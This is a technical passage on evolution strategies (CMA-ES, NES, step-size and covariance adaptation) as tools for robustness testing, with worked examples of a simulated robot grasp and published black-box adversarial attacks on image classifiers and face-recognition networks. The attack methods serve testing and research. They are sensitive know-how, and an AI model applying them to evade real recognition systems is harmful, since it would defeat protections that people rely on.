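The person did not rank the K chosen images. Salamati and colleagues state that the updates depend only on which candidates are in the top K. This is true if the chosen candidates have equal weights, but their formula for the mean also allows unequal weights, and then the order matters. With the default weights, reversing the order of the top three lamp settings would move the new mean from (0.90, 0.87) to (1.18, 0.53). Anyone collecting unordered choices should therefore use equal weights.

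The number of questions depended on what the search varied. For some images, it changed only three numbers, which darkened the red, green and blue channels. Three rounds were then enough, and in each the person picked 5 of at most 20 images. When the search changed individual pixels, it ran for 100 or 180 rounds, and the person picked two of four images in each. Four is far fewer than Hansen's default of 26 for the 1,600 pixel values of a traffic-sign image. A small population keeps each question easy, but the person has to answer many more.

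Salamati and colleagues also tested whether different people would make the same choices. Twenty participants looked at ten sets of up to 20 misclassified images and picked the five closest to each original. On average, a participant's picks differed from the group's average by 0.73 of a choice. Random picks from 20 images would have differed by about 3.6, so participants did agree, although sets with fewer images would make agreement easier. Picks based on the L1 norm differed from the group's average by 1.18. This is evidence that the L1 norm diverges from human judgement, but the difference between 1.18 and the participants' 0.73 is less than half a choice out of five.

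For comparison, they ran the attack without people, using the L1 norm as the objective. They gave correctly classified images a huge penalty so that these ranked behind every misclassified one. As with the bonus for a dropped cup, the exact size doesn't matter because the method uses only the ranking. On handwritten digits, with 720 evaluations per image, both CMA-ES and a genetic algorithm found a misclassified version of every image tested. For one of the two networks, the average change per digit class ranged from 0.9% to 6.6% with CMA-ES and from 13% to 19% with the genetic algorithm.

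A further test used networks that Salamati and colleagues had trained to resist small changes to every pixel. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, limited to changes of the size used in training, succeeded in 0% to 37% of cases, while CMA-ES with human judgement succeeded in 47% to 83%. The comparison is uneven because CMA-ES had no such limit, and any misclassified digit that a person could still read counted as a success. The results show that the training did not protect the networks against other kinds of changes that leave a digit readable.

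### The search gradient

Natural evolution strategies (NES) reach a similar update through calculus. They treat the average objective under the search distribution as a function of the distribution's parameters θ:

J(θ) = E[f(x)] = ∫ f(x) π(x | θ) dx

where π is the density of the search distribution. A gradient of J shows how to change the distribution so that the average candidate does more damage. Since ∇ log π = ∇π / π, one can replace ∇π with π ∇ log π. This substitution is the *log-likelihood trick*, and it gives

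∇J = ∫ f(x) ∇π(x | θ) dx = ∫ f(x) [∇ log π(x | θ)] π(x | θ) dx = E[f(x) ∇ log π(x | θ)]

The last expression is an average over the search distribution, so the tester can estimate it by sampling. The only derivative it contains is that of π, which the tester chose. The tester only has to evaluate the objective f, which includes the renderer, network and contact physics.

For a round Gaussian with mean m and width σ, write each candidate as x_i = m + σε_i with ε_i drawn from N(0, I). The derivative of log π with respect to the mean is then (x_i − m)/σ² = ε_i/σ, and the estimate from λ samples is

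g ≈ (1/(λσ)) Σ f(m + σε_i) ε_i

The vector g weights each sampled direction in proportion to the objective value found there. For the six grasps in the table, g = (0.155, 0.134), which points 41° from the rail's axis in the plane of the two coordinates. CMA-ES moved the mean at 44°, so the two methods nearly agree on direction.

The agreement depends on the values chosen for the objective. Adding 2 to all six scores leaves their order unchanged, so CMA-ES makes the same move, but the estimated gradient becomes (0.688, 0.334), which points at 26°. The added constant makes no difference on average, because the random directions cancel, but they don't cancel exactly in any one batch of six.

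Sampling in pairs removes this problem. For every direction ε_i, the method evaluates both m + σε_i and m − σε_i, and with k directions, or 2k evaluations, the estimate is

g ≈ (1/(2kσ)) Σ [f(m + σε_i) − f(m − σε_i)] ε_i

Any constant added to all the scores now cancels in each difference. Suppose a lamp at (1.0, 0.8) gives an objective of 0.45 and one at (−1.0, −0.8) gives 0.09. Half the difference is 0.18, so this pair contributes 0.18 · (1.0, 0.8), even if 2 is added to both scores.

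Ilyas and colleagues used this paired estimator in their attack on image classifiers, where f was the probability the classifier gave to the wrong label they wanted. After each estimate, the attack took a step of projected gradient descent using only the sign of g for each pixel, so multiplying f by ten would not change the step. But the raw values of f still weight the sampled directions, so replacing the probability with its logarithm could reverse the sign for some pixels.

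With 50 random directions in an image with 268,203 pixel values, an estimate like this typically captures only about 1/5,000 of the true gradient's squared length, so the two are nearly at right angles. The estimate still points uphill if f is close to linear over the range sampled, because each pair then contributes a move in whichever of its two directions increases f.

The usual NES attack thus differs from both CMA-ES and the full method in *Natural Evolution Strategies* by using raw objective values and a round cloud of fixed width. The full method adapts the covariance matrix and replaces objective values with rank-based utilities modelled on the CMA-ES weights. With six candidates, the top three receive utilities of 0.586, 0.293 and 0.122 before the method subtracts one sixth from every candidate's utility.

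The full method also corrects a fault in the plain gradient, whose factor of 1/σ makes updates grow as the cloud shrinks. When σ falls from 1 to 0.01, a typical update becomes 100 times as large while the cloud becomes 100 times as narrow, so the mean can jump far away from an optimum it had almost reached. The *natural gradient* avoids this by measuring a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than the distribution's parameters. It multiplies the plain gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the distribution is to each parameter. For the mean of a round Gaussian, the inverse is σ²I, so ε_i/σ becomes σε_i, which equals x_i − m. The update is then a weighted sum of the candidates' displacements from the mean, as in CMA-ES.

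### Ranking as part of the theory

NES starts from the average objective and adds ranking afterwards to make the method more stable. Ollivier and colleagues instead build ranking into the quantity being maximised, in a framework they call information-geometric optimisation. They replace f(x) with a score that depends on what fraction of the current search distribution does better than x. A simple version of this score is 1 if a lamp setting falls in the worst quarter for the arm and 0 otherwise.

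The framework keeps these scores fixed while it calculates each step. If it recalculated them as the distribution moved, a quarter of the draws would always fall in the top quarter. The average score would then be one quarter for every distribution, so its gradient would be zero.

For a Gaussian described by its mean and covariance matrix, following the natural gradient of this score gives the CMA-ES rule for the mean. It also gives the part of the covariance update that uses the current generation's ranking, provided both updates use the same learning rate. By default, CMA-ES uses different rates when the population is small. It also adds evolution paths and step-size control, which the framework doesn't cover.

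Ollivier and colleagues prove that the update computed from samples approaches the exact one as the population grows. Their proof gives no population size at which the two become close, but they presume it would be larger than those used in practice. Akimoto and Ollivier (2012), in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization*, add that a learning rate of at most 1 guarantees steady improvement in a chosen quantile, such as the slip that a quarter of the draws exceed. This guarantee cannot hold for every batch of six random lamp settings, because some batches will rank in a misleading order by chance.

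### Running a generation in parallel

The six lamp settings in a generation depend only on the current mean, step size and covariance matrix, so six simulators can test them at the same time. The generations must run one after another, because the next six settings depend on the new mean, which the program can't calculate until it has ranked all six results.

With six machines and λ = 6, a budget of 1,000 thirty-second grasps takes 167 generations, or about 84 minutes, compared with over eight hours on one machine. A hundred machines would be no faster unless the tester also increased λ. With λ = 100, the search would finish in ten generations and five minutes, but the mean would move only ten times. Pure random search can run all its draws at once, since none depends on an earlier result.

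Whether larger generations are worthwhile depends on how much more progress they make. Hansen estimates that progress per generation grows roughly in proportion to μ_eff if the step size suits the population. Progress per evaluation then stays about the same, so extra machines save time with few additional queries. This growth can't continue indefinitely, because with two attack parameters the hundredth grasp in a generation adds little information about the slope beyond the first fifty. In the worst case Hansen gives, convergence per evaluation slows in proportion to λ, and the extra machines save no time.

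The population size should also suit the number of machines. On four machines, six grasps take two rounds and leave two machines idle in the second, so λ = 8 takes the same time and gives two more results. Uneven running times also leave machines idle, because the generation waits for its slowest grasp. If a run can hang, the tester needs a time limit and a rule for ranking runs that exceed it.

Reusing old results can help when simulator runs are scarcer than machines. *Natural Evolution Strategies* describes *importance mixing*, which keeps an old candidate with a probability that depends on how likely the new distribution is to produce it, relative to the old one. It then draws only enough new candidates to fill the batch. After the lamp's first generation, with the default refresh rate of 0.1, the method would certainly keep the top three settings and would keep the fifth with a probability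 of about 8%. On average it would need between two and three new grasps instead of six. However, the three settings that moved the mean to the right would also take part in the next ranking, so any luck in their first results would count twice.

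## Covariance adaptation and its cost in high dimensions

The search drew the lamp's first six settings from a round distribution, which is a poor fit if glare causes the failures. In that case, the bad settings to the right of the cup form a narrow diagonal ridge along which distance and brightness increase together.

Suppose the mean is already on the ridge, and the bad settings are those within 0.1 units of its crest. A round cloud with σ = 1 puts about 8% of its draws there. Shrinking the cloud to σ = 0.1 raises the share to 68%, but the draws then reach only a tenth as far along the ridge. A tilted cloud with a standard deviation of 1 along the ridge and 0.1 across it reaches as far as the first cloud and still puts 68% of its draws within 0.1 of the crest. The waste from a round cloud grows quickly with more parameters. With five parameters and a ridge that is narrow in four directions,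 the round cloud with σ = 1 comes within 0.1 of the crest in all four about once in 25,000 draws.

The best shape depends on the curvature of the landscape. Suppose the objective falls away from the highest point of the ridge as ½(u² + 100v²), where u is the distance along the ridge from that point and v is the distance across it. The Hessian of this fall, its matrix of second derivatives, has diagonal entries 1 and 100. Its inverse has diagonal entries 1 and 0.01, which are the variances of the tilted cloud along and across the ridge. Hansen shows that setting C to the inverse Hessian is equivalent to stretching the space until the ridge becomes a round hill. Based on good intuition and strong experimental evidence, he assumes that this shape is optimal up to a constant factor, though he noted in 2016 that a rigorous proof was missing. CMA-ES has to learn this shape from rankings alone.

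### The update

After each generation, CMA-ES replaces the covariance matrix by a mixture of three terms:

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ) C + c₁ p pᵀ + c_μ Σ w_i y_i y_iᵀ

The first term is the old matrix, slightly reduced. In the second, p is the evolution path, a decaying sum of recent moves of the mean. The third uses the best steps of the current generation. Here y_i = (x_(i) − m)/σ is the step from the old mean to the i-th ranked candidate, and w_i is its weight. The learning rates c₁ and c_μ set how much the second and third terms count.

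The product y yᵀ turns a step into a matrix. For the lamp's best step, (1.0, 0.8), the matrix is (1.00, 0.80; 0.80, 0.64), with a semicolon between rows. On its own, this matrix describes a cloud that lies entirely on the line through the step, so it has rank one. Adding a little of it to C stretches the sampling cloud along that line and makes similar steps more likely. The third term adds up μ of these rank-one matrices, which is why it is called the rank-μ update.

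With the weights 0.637, 0.285 and 0.078, the lamp's three best steps give

Σ w_i y_i y_iᵀ ≈ (0.88, 0.70; 0.70, 0.82)

Take an illustrative c_μ of 0.2 and leave out the path for now. The old matrix was the identity, so the new one is

C ≈ 0.8 · (1, 0; 0, 1) + 0.2 · (0.88, 0.70; 0.70, 0.82) ≈ (0.98, 0.14; 0.14, 0.96)

The two numbers on the diagonal are the variances of position and brightness, and they have hardly changed. The covariance is now 0.14, a correlation of about 0.15, so draws further to the right tend to be brighter. The long axis of the cloud is 1.05 long and points 44° from the rail's axis, and the short axis is 0.91 long. The next six settings will therefore look almost as scattered as the first six.

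This caution is deliberate because six grasps are weak evidence about the shape of the landscape. If the ranking were random, the expected change in C would be zero, but any single batch would still tilt the cloud in some direction. We also can't tell from one generation whether the diagonal is a ridge or just the uphill direction, since the update stretches the cloud along a plain slope too.

Each update multiplies the old covariance matrix C by a factor below one, so the weight of earlier generations shrinks over time. With c_μ = 0.2 and no evolution path, the starting matrix keeps 80% of its weight after one generation, 33% after five and 11% after ten. Hansen calls 1/c_μ the time horizon. Here it is five generations, and roughly 63% of the information in C comes from those last five.

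A larger learning rate would make the method forget old steps faster and adapt sooner, but the estimate would then rest on too few steps. Hansen reports that a reliable estimate from a single generation needs μ_eff, the effective number of selected candidates, to be about ten times the number of parameters, n. For the lamp, that means a μ_eff of 20 and about 80 grasps per generation, instead of 2 and six. If the learning rate is too large, the matrix degenerates and the cloud collapses onto a line or plane. A rate of μ_eff/n² is rather conservative when there are many parameters, while μ_eff/n^1.5 appears to be slightly too fast to be stable. Hansen leaves open which exponent between them is best.

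### Steps from the old mean

The ordinary covariance of the three best lamp settings measures their spread around their own average, (0.90, 0.87). With the same weights, it is (0.08, −0.07; −0.07, 0.07). The variances are less than a tenth as large, and the correlation has changed from positive to negative, so lamps further to the right would tend to be dimmer.

Both results are correct, but they describe different things. The three settings lie about equally far up the diagonal, so there is almost no spread in that direction. They share the step that took them there, which appears only when the calculation starts from the old mean. A cloud fitted to the spread would be thinnest in the direction in which the search is making progress.

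Hansen demonstrates the effect on a uniform slope, using the best 50 of 150 samples. The variance in the uphill direction grows with each generation when measured from the old mean, but shrinks geometrically when measured from the new one. In the second case, the search can stop far from any optimum even though the slope never ends. The cross-entropy method, a close relative of CMA-ES that refits a distribution to its best samples, measures from the new mean. The choice of mean can make little difference if the population is large and the initial cloud wide, but with six grasps it determines whether the search keeps moving.

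### The evolution path

The product y yᵀ loses the sign of a step, since (1.0, 0.8) and (−1.0, −0.8) give the same matrix. A mean that moves steadily up the diagonal and one that jumps back and forth along it would therefore stretch the cloud equally. The evolution path restores the difference by adding up the moves before squaring them:

p ← (1 − c_c) p + √(c_c (2 − c_c) μ_eff) · (m_new − m_old)/σ

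The path p starts at zero, and c_c determines how quickly the influence of earlier steps decays. The square root keeps p at the scale of a single draw from N(0, C) when the ranking is random. CMA-ES keeps a separate path for the step size.

For the lamp, Hansen's default c_c is 0.62, and the path after the first generation is (1.18, 1.14). If the mean made the same move again, the path would become 1.38 times as long, whereas if the mean moved back to where it started, the path would point the other way and be 0.62 times as long. Because the rank-one term scales with the square of the path's length, it would add nearly five times as much variance after the repeated move as after the reversed one.

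At small population sizes, the path contributes most of the covariance update. For two parameters and six candidates, the defaults are c₁ ≈ 0.155 and c_μ ≈ 0.058, so the 0.2 used above is higher than either default. With the default rates and the path included, the first generation gives C ≈ (1.06, 0.25; 0.25, 1.04), and the path accounts for 0.21 of the off-diagonal 0.25. The rank-μ term matters more in large populations because each generation contains many selected steps.

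Since 2016, the default version has also used the worse half of the candidates, with negative weights so that their steps remove variance. The lamp's worst grasp, at (0.2, −1.1), changed almost only brightness, so its negative weight would narrow the cloud mainly in that direction. The fifth grasp, at (−1.0, −0.9), lies on the same diagonal as the best one but on the opposite side of the mean. Opposite steps affect the covariance in the same way, so the fifth grasp's negative weight removes some of the stretch that the best grasp added. Hansen rescales the negative terms so that they cannot make a variance negative.

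### The price of a full matrix

A covariance matrix for n parameters has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries. The lamp's two parameters, position and brightness, need three entries and six parameters need 21, but the pixel values of a 224 by 224 colour image need more than 11 billion. At eight bytes per entry, the image's matrix would take up about 90 gigabytes.

Computation also grows with the number of parameters, n. CMA-ES must repeatedly decompose C into its axes to sample from it. Doing this only every few generations keeps the work per candidate roughly proportional to n². By Hansen's formula, the overhead per evaluation on an old 2.5 GHz Pentium 4 would be 0.3 milliseconds for 100 parameters and 11 minutes for the image.

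Learning the covariance matrix C also takes queries, and this is the more serious problem for a tester with a slow simulator. The learning rates have to fall roughly as 1/n², because the same few rankings must determine many more entries as n grows. The last column below shows how many evaluations it takes to replace about 63% of C, using Hansen's default rates in the update given above.

| Parameters | Entries in C | Default λ | Evaluations to renew most of C |
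|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 6 | 21 | 9 | 130 |
| 10 | 55 | 10 | 280 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 17 | 21,000 |
| 6,075 (a 45 × 45 colour grid) | 18 million | 30 | 71 million |
| 150,528 (a 224 × 224 colour image) | 11 billion | 39 | 44 billion |

A tester with ten parameters and 1,000 simulator runs can use the full covariance matrix. With 200 runs, the search would end before the matrix had adapted. This may partly explain why CMA-ES fell further behind the gradient methods in the traffic-sign experiments of Venkatesh and colleagues when the number of parameters rose from seven to seventeen. At default settings, adapting the matrix would take about 160 evaluations with seven parameters and about 710 with seventeen, and each search had 225.

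The table's estimates are too pessimistic for a landscape with a single long ridge. There, learning a nearly optimal matrix takes a number of evaluations proportional to n rather than n², provided the path's memory grows in proportion to n. This is because the moves of the mean add up along the one dominant direction, so the path represents that direction much more accurately than any single step does. The search can also find failures while C is still nearly round, as long as the slope is easy to follow.

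### Keeping only the diagonal

The simplest way to save memory and computing time is to store only the n variances and set every covariance to zero. Raymond Ros and Nikolaus Hansen introduced this version in 2008 as separable CMA-ES, or sep-CMA-ES. *MMES* (2022) explains that memory and computing time per candidate both fall from n² to n. Sep-CMA-ES can also learn faster because it has fewer numbers to estimate.

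The cloud can still be longer in one parameter than in another, but it can no longer tilt. In the lamp's update, sep-CMA-ES would keep the variances of 0.98 and 0.96 and discard the covariance of 0.14, the only informative entry. The ideal cloud for a ridge at 45°, with a standard deviation of 1 along the ridge and 0.1 across it, has a variance of about 0.5 in each of the two original parameters, so discarding the covariance makes the cloud round again.

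A tester who suspects such a ridge can often remove the tilt by choosing different parameters. For example, the search can vary the distance and the amount of light reaching the cup, and the program can calculate the brightness from these two. The ridge then runs parallel to an axis, so a diagonal matrix can describe it. This works only for relations the tester already knows about, while a full matrix can also capture unexpected ones.

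Ignoring correlations between parameters may be worthwhile even where they exist. *LM-CMA* (2015) reports that sep-CMA-ES outperformed the full method on the Rosenbrock function with more than 100 parameters. This standard test function has a narrow curved valley in which neighbouring parameters depend on each other, so it should favour a full matrix. The diagonal method is still in use, for example in *PhysibleMDM* (2026), which applies it to a generator of human movements to make the results physically feasible.

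### Keeping a few directions

Some methods fall between the diagonal and the full matrix by storing a small number of directions. If a problem with 100 parameters has one diagonal ridge, a round cloud stretched along one direction can describe the ridge with about 100 numbers instead of the full matrix's 5,050. *A Computationally Efficient Limited Memory CMA-ES for Large Scale Optimization* (2014) describes a method of this kind, which adapts one predominant direction and can solve problems with strong dependencies between parameters using computation proportional to n, the number of parameters.

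Using more directions allows more complicated shapes but saves less computation. A version from 2007 keeps the m longest axes of the cloud, which takes on the order of m²n operations. With the suggested m near the square root of n, this rises to n², and the method has much the same limits as the original.

Later designs avoid this by never building the matrix. They store a short list of vectors, such as earlier evolution paths, and apply them one after another to a sample from a round distribution. *Limited-Memory Matrix Adaptation for Large Scale Black-box Optimization* (2017) tests one such method, LM-MA-ES, on mathematical functions with 128 to 8,192 parameters. Its computing time per candidate grows as n log n, where n is the number of parameters. Rotating the test functions did not harm its performance, whereas the performance of a diagonal method depends on how the ridges lie relative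 to the axes. LM-MA-ES was always faster than a full-matrix method, in some cases by a factor of 100.

These speed-ups barely help a tester whose simulator takes thirty seconds per grasp. The test functions take almost no time to evaluate, so the speed-ups come from reducing the optimiser's own computation. At 100 parameters, the full method's overhead is under a millisecond, so removing it would not noticeably shorten the test. Low-rank methods help such a tester only if they use fewer queries, which depends on the landscape. LM-MA-ES scaled better than its predecessor LM-CMA on the Rosenbrock function and on a function with a single steep direction, but worse on one with a single long ridge.

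### Searching fewer numbers

A more radical remedy for images is to search over fewer variables than there are pixel values. Neighbouring pixels tend to affect a classifier in similar ways, so an attack can change them together. *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) adopts a scheme that divides the image into squares and adds the same noise to every pixel in a square. With squares of 16 by 16 pixels, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels needs 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 variables instead of 150,528. A variant searches over values on a coarse grid and interpolates between them, which gives smooth transitions instead of visible blocks.

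In *You Only Query Once*, Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021) use the word "tile" differently, to mean one small square pattern that their search designs and repeats across the whole image. An 8 by 8 tile has only 192 numbers. The pattern can vary from pixel to pixel, but every copy is the same. A coarse grid can vary between regions of the image, but not within a single square. Willmott and colleagues describe tile size as a compromise, because a small tile is easier to optimise but a larger one allows perturbations that may fool the classifier more often.

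Either scheme makes the search much smaller, but by the same calculation as in the table, renewing most of a full matrix C for 588 numbers would still take about 680,000 evaluations. The reduced search also can't find any failure that needs a finer or less regular pattern, so finding nothing on a coarse grid is little evidence about the full image. Lamp positions and camera angles have no neighbours to merge with, but a tester rarely has more than about a dozen of them.

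### An attack on face recognition

*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) combined a diagonal covariance matrix with a coarse grid to attack three face-recognition networks that returned only a decision, such as whether two photographs showed the same person. The aim was to change a photograph as little as possible and still get the wrong decision.

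When an attacker can see only the network's decisions, small changes to the original photograph usually don't change the output. Dong and colleagues therefore started from an image that already produced the wrong decision. They used random noise to stop the network from recognising a face, and a picture of the target person to impersonate someone. The search then moved this image towards the original photograph and rejected any step that restored the correct decision. The objective was the distance to the original, which gives a graded score even though the network returns only a yes or no.

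The method is a (1+1) evolution strategy, with one current image and one new candidate at a time, of which it keeps the better. The photographs had 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values, and the search took place on a grid of 45 × 45 × 3 = 6,075. After each successful step z, it updated the path and the variance of each grid value:

p ← (1 − c_c) p + √(c_c (2 − c_c)) · z/σ

c_ii ← (1 − c_cov) c_ii + c_cov p_i²

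These are the path and rank-one update of CMA-ES, restricted to the diagonal. With c_cov = 0.001, the time horizon is 1,000 successful steps. The attack also used the variances to choose which grid values to change. Each candidate changed only a twentieth of them, and those with large variances were more likely to be chosen.

Dong and colleagues also biased each step towards the original photograph. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random step is almost at right angles to any given direction, so it nearly always leads away from the photograph. They prove that, for a fixed search distribution without this bias, the chance of an improvement falls at least as fast as 1/n², where n is the number of dimensions. They adjusted the strength of the bias to keep about one step in five successful.

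The table shows the average distortion for attacks on one network, ArcFace, meant to prevent recognition in 500 pairs of photographs. Distortion is the mean squared change per pixel value, in units of 0.00001, with pixel values scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 280 | 15 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Random walk along the decision boundary | 2,400 | 1,600 | 150 | 2.3 |
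| Gradient estimates from distances to the boundary | 1,500 | 540 | 260 | 9.9 |
| NES with labels only | 14,000 | 3,900 | 2,300 | 1,500 |

A distortion of 15 means a typical change of about three brightness levels out of 255, and a distortion of 1.6 means about one level. The new attack was far ahead at 5,000 queries, but the random walk had almost caught up by 100,000. The new attack's advantage is therefore speed, and only over methods that were current in 2019.

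Little of that advantage came from adapting the covariance. When Dong and colleagues searched the pixels directly and let the attack run for 10,000 queries, adapting the variances reduced the distortion by only 4% to 10%, depending on the network and the type of attack. For ArcFace in the test above, the distortion fell from 42 to 38. Changing only some of the values at a time brought it down to 30 when they were chosen uniformly and to 26 when they were chosen according to the variances. The complete attack, which also used the coarse grid, reached 5.2. Searching fewer values thus seems to have helped much more than adapting the variances, although a 15 by 15 grid was too coarse and left relatively large distortions.

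The ablation doesn't show whether learning correlations helps, because the attack never learnt any. Meunier and colleagues compared CMA-ES with a full matrix and with a diagonal one, using square tiles and a classifier that returned scores. They tried to make the classifier assign a particular wrong label to each of 1,000 images within 100,000 queries. The full version succeeded on every image and the diagonal version on 94%, but the diagonal version typically needed fewer queries, with a median of 3,797 against 4,692. Meunier and colleagues attribute the full version's success to greater precision, though it took much longer to run. Learnt correlations can hardly be the whole explanation, because the full version needed 6,662 queries on average, which with 100 parameters is enough to renew only about a quarter of the matrix.

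## Step-size control and stopping

The covariance matrix C sets the shape of the cloud of samples, but it changes too slowly to control the cloud's overall width. Hansen gives a formula for the best step size σ on a smooth, round hill. With ten parameters, and equal weights on the best five of ten candidates, σ should be about half the distance from the mean to the top, so it has to halve every time that distance halves.

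To keep progressing as fast as possible on such a hill, the cloud of samples must narrow by about 22% within ten evaluations, which is one generation at the default population size. With Hansen's default learning rates and no negative weights, adapting the covariance matrix C can narrow the cloud by at most 1.8% in one generation. CMA-ES therefore adapts the step size σ separately, and σ can shrink by up to 20% in one generation.

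### Steps that are too short or too long

Suppose the lamp search starts with σ = 0.01 instead of 1. The candidates then differ by about 2 mm in lamp position and less than 1% in brightness. On a steady slope, the default weights move the mean by about one σ per generation, so moving the lamp 20 cm takes about 100 generations, or 600 grasps. In the first six grasps, slip rose by roughly 3 mm per unit of distance, so slip would differ by a few hundredths of a millimetre among these candidates. If the simulator rounds slip to a tenth of a millimetre, most of them tie, and the search may also stall.

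With σ = 10, only about one draw in 18 falls inside both bounds. If the program clips the rest, 58% of all candidates land in the four corners of the search space, one of which is the dimmest lamp at the far left of the rail. If it resamples them, the accepted draws spread almost evenly over the whole space, and moving the mean hardly changes where the next draws fall, so the method behaves almost the same as pure random search.

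Hansen suggests starting σ at 0.3 times the width of the search range, which is 1.8 for the lamp. About 18% of the first draws would then fall outside the bounds, compared with 0.5% for σ = 1. Starting at σ = 1 still meets his looser condition that the optimum should lie within three σ of the starting mean in each parameter.

### The one-fifth rule

The oldest method of adapting σ, the one-fifth rule, counts successes. It suits the (1+1) strategy, where a candidate succeeds if it replaces the current configuration. Very short steps on a smooth slope succeed about half the time but gain little, while very long steps overshoot and rarely succeed. The rule lengthens the steps when more than a fifth of the candidates succeed and shortens them when fewer do. On a round hill with many parameters, progress is fastest at a success rate of about 27%, so the rule's 20% target makes the steps slightly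 longer than ideal.

The version that Meunier and colleagues used against image classifiers doubles the step size σ after each success and multiplies it by 2^(−1/4), or about 0.84, after each failure. One success followed by four failures takes σ from 1 to 2, then to 1.68, 1.41, 1.19 and back to 1, so σ has no net change when exactly one candidate in five succeeds.

The rule takes little computation and reacts quickly, but it can go wrong when the simulator is noisy. If one grasp happens to give an unusually high slip and the program stores that score, later candidates repeatedly fail to beat it. σ then halves every four grasps, even though the steps may have been the right length.

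### Comparing the path with a random walk

CMA-ES discards its old mean in every generation, so it has no current configuration to compare new samples against. It instead uses *cumulative step-size adaptation*, which adjusts σ based on how successive moves of the mean add up. σ should grow when the moves point the same way, because fewer, longer steps would cover the same distance, and shrink when they cancel out, because the mean is probably jumping back and forth across an optimum.

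The method keeps its own evolution path, p_σ, which starts at zero:

p_σ ← (1 − c_σ) p_σ + √(c_σ (2 − c_σ) μ_eff) · C^(−1/2) (m_new − m_old)/σ

This path differs from the path for C only in the constant c_σ and the factor C^(−1/2). The factor scales each move relative to the width of the cloud in that direction. If the cloud has a standard deviation of 1 along a ridge and 0.1 across it, a move of 0.1 across the ridge counts as much as a move of 1 along it. Without this factor, the path's expected length would depend on its direction.

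The update then compares the path's length with E‖N(0, I)‖, its expected length under a random ranking:

σ ← σ · exp[(c_σ/d_σ) (‖p_σ‖ / E‖N(0, I)‖ − 1)]

The damping constant d_σ limits how much σ changes in each update. For two parameters and six candidates, Hansen's defaults are c_σ = 0.446 and d_σ = 1.446. The lamp's first generation moved the mean by 1.25. Multiplying this by the square root in the path formula, 1.19, gives a path length of 1.48, which is 18% longer than the expected 1.25. The update therefore multiplies σ by exp(0.309 × 0.18), or about 1.06, so the next six lamp settings will scatter 6% more widely.

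This change is small because one generation provides little evidence. If the second move has the same direction and the same length relative to the width of the new cloud, the path grows to 2.30 and σ increases by another 29%. If the second move goes straight back instead, the path shrinks to 0.66 and σ falls by 14%. When moves of the length expected under a random ranking keep pointing the same way, σ eventually grows fast enough to double in less than three generations. When they keep reversing, it halves in about five.

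Rapid growth in σ can help when the worst configurations lie on the bounds and the search uses a tanh mapping, which puts those bounds at infinity. Meunier and colleagues expected this in their attacks on images, so they favoured methods that adapt σ quickly. For their (1+1) strategy, they also tried drawing steps from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very long steps.

Cumulative step-size adaptation targets the path length that a random ranking would produce, so it leaves σ roughly unchanged both when the step size is right and when the ranking is mostly noise. Hansen calls path length the best measure he knows for strategies that average several candidates, but notes that it fails to find nearly optimal step sizes when the objective is very noisy.

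### What tied scores do to the step size

Pass-or-fail scores cause a similar problem because a run of safe grasps gives no information about the right step size. σ still changes, and whether it grows or shrinks depends on how the program treats ties. In the (1+1) strategy that Meunier and colleagues used, a candidate succeeds if it is at least as good as the current configuration, so every safe grasp doubles σ. If the program required a strict improvement, every safe grasp would shrink σ.

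When candidates tie, CMA-ES can also increase or decrease σ, depending on how the program handles the ties. If tied candidates stay in the order in which the program drew them, the ranking is random and σ drifts. After 100 such generations, σ would be more than nine times too wide or too narrow in about a third of searches. Averaging the weights of tied candidates, as Ollivier and colleagues propose, makes the mean move less. This shortens the path, so σ shrinks by about 12% per generation unless the program recalculates μ_eff for the averaged weights. Hansen's sample code instead increases σ, multiplying it by an extra 1.66 when the best of six candidates ties with the fifth.

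The table shows typical results for the lamp search after 60 safe grasps in a row, with σ starting at 1 and the bounds ignored.

| Strategy | Treatment of ties | σ after 60 safe grasps |
|---|---|---|
| (1+1) | A tie counts as a success | about 10¹⁸ |
| (1+1) | A tie counts as a failure | 0.00003 |
| CMA-ES | Ties stay in the order drawn | roughly 0.5 to 2 |
| CMA-ES | Averaged weights | about 0.3 |
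| CMA-ES | Hansen's extra widening | about 150 |

Widening is the safer error here because a wider cloud may reach a setting where the cup falls, whereas a shrinking cloud can be mistaken for convergence on an optimum. The same thing can happen after the search finds a region where all six candidates drop the cup and tie again. A graded score such as slip prevents most of these ties. If some remain, the tester can hold σ fixed for any generation whose scores are all equal.

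### Learning-rate adaptation

The step size determines how far the candidates spread. The learning rates determine how much of each calculated update the search applies. Small learning rates help when single generations are unreliable, because the search then averages over more generations.

*CMA-ES with Learning Rate Adaptation* (Nomura, Akimoto and Ono, 2024) presents LRA-CMA-ES, which sets the learning rates during the search. It uses one rate, η_m, for the mean and another, η_Σ, for the full covariance σ²C. For each, it estimates a signal-to-noise ratio from past generations, defined as the squared length of the average update divided by the variance around that average. It then steers the rate towards this ratio divided by 1.4, with an upper limit of 1. If the ratio is 0.14, the rate settles near 0.1.

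LRA-CMA-ES still runs ordinary step-size control in every generation, but it applies only a fraction of the resulting change to σ²C. It also rescales σ whenever η_m changes, so σ doubles if η_m falls from 1 to 0.5. This combination of a lower η_m and a larger σ also helps with a noisy simulator.

This rescaling may be why some robustness papers confuse learning-rate adaptation with step-size adaptation. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a study of robot-control models, describes learning-rate adaptation as a way to adjust the step size σ. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2024), which tests vision-language models, correctly names cumulative step-size adaptation as the rule for σ. The difference matters to anyone repeating an experiment, because standard CMA-ES already adapts σ, while learning-rate adaptation is an addition that makes the search more cautious and often slower.

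Nomura and colleagues tested LRA-CMA-ES on mathematical functions with 10 to 40 parameters, including the Rastrigin function, which is shaped like a bowl covered in regular ripples that create many local optima. LRA-CMA-ES found its global optimum in all 30 trials at each size, even at 40 parameters with the default population of 15, while standard CMA-ES often failed. A small fixed learning rate also worked on several functions with many local optima, but it was slow on easy functions. On the hardest version of another rippled function, LRA-CMA-ES did worse than a well-chosen fixed rate.

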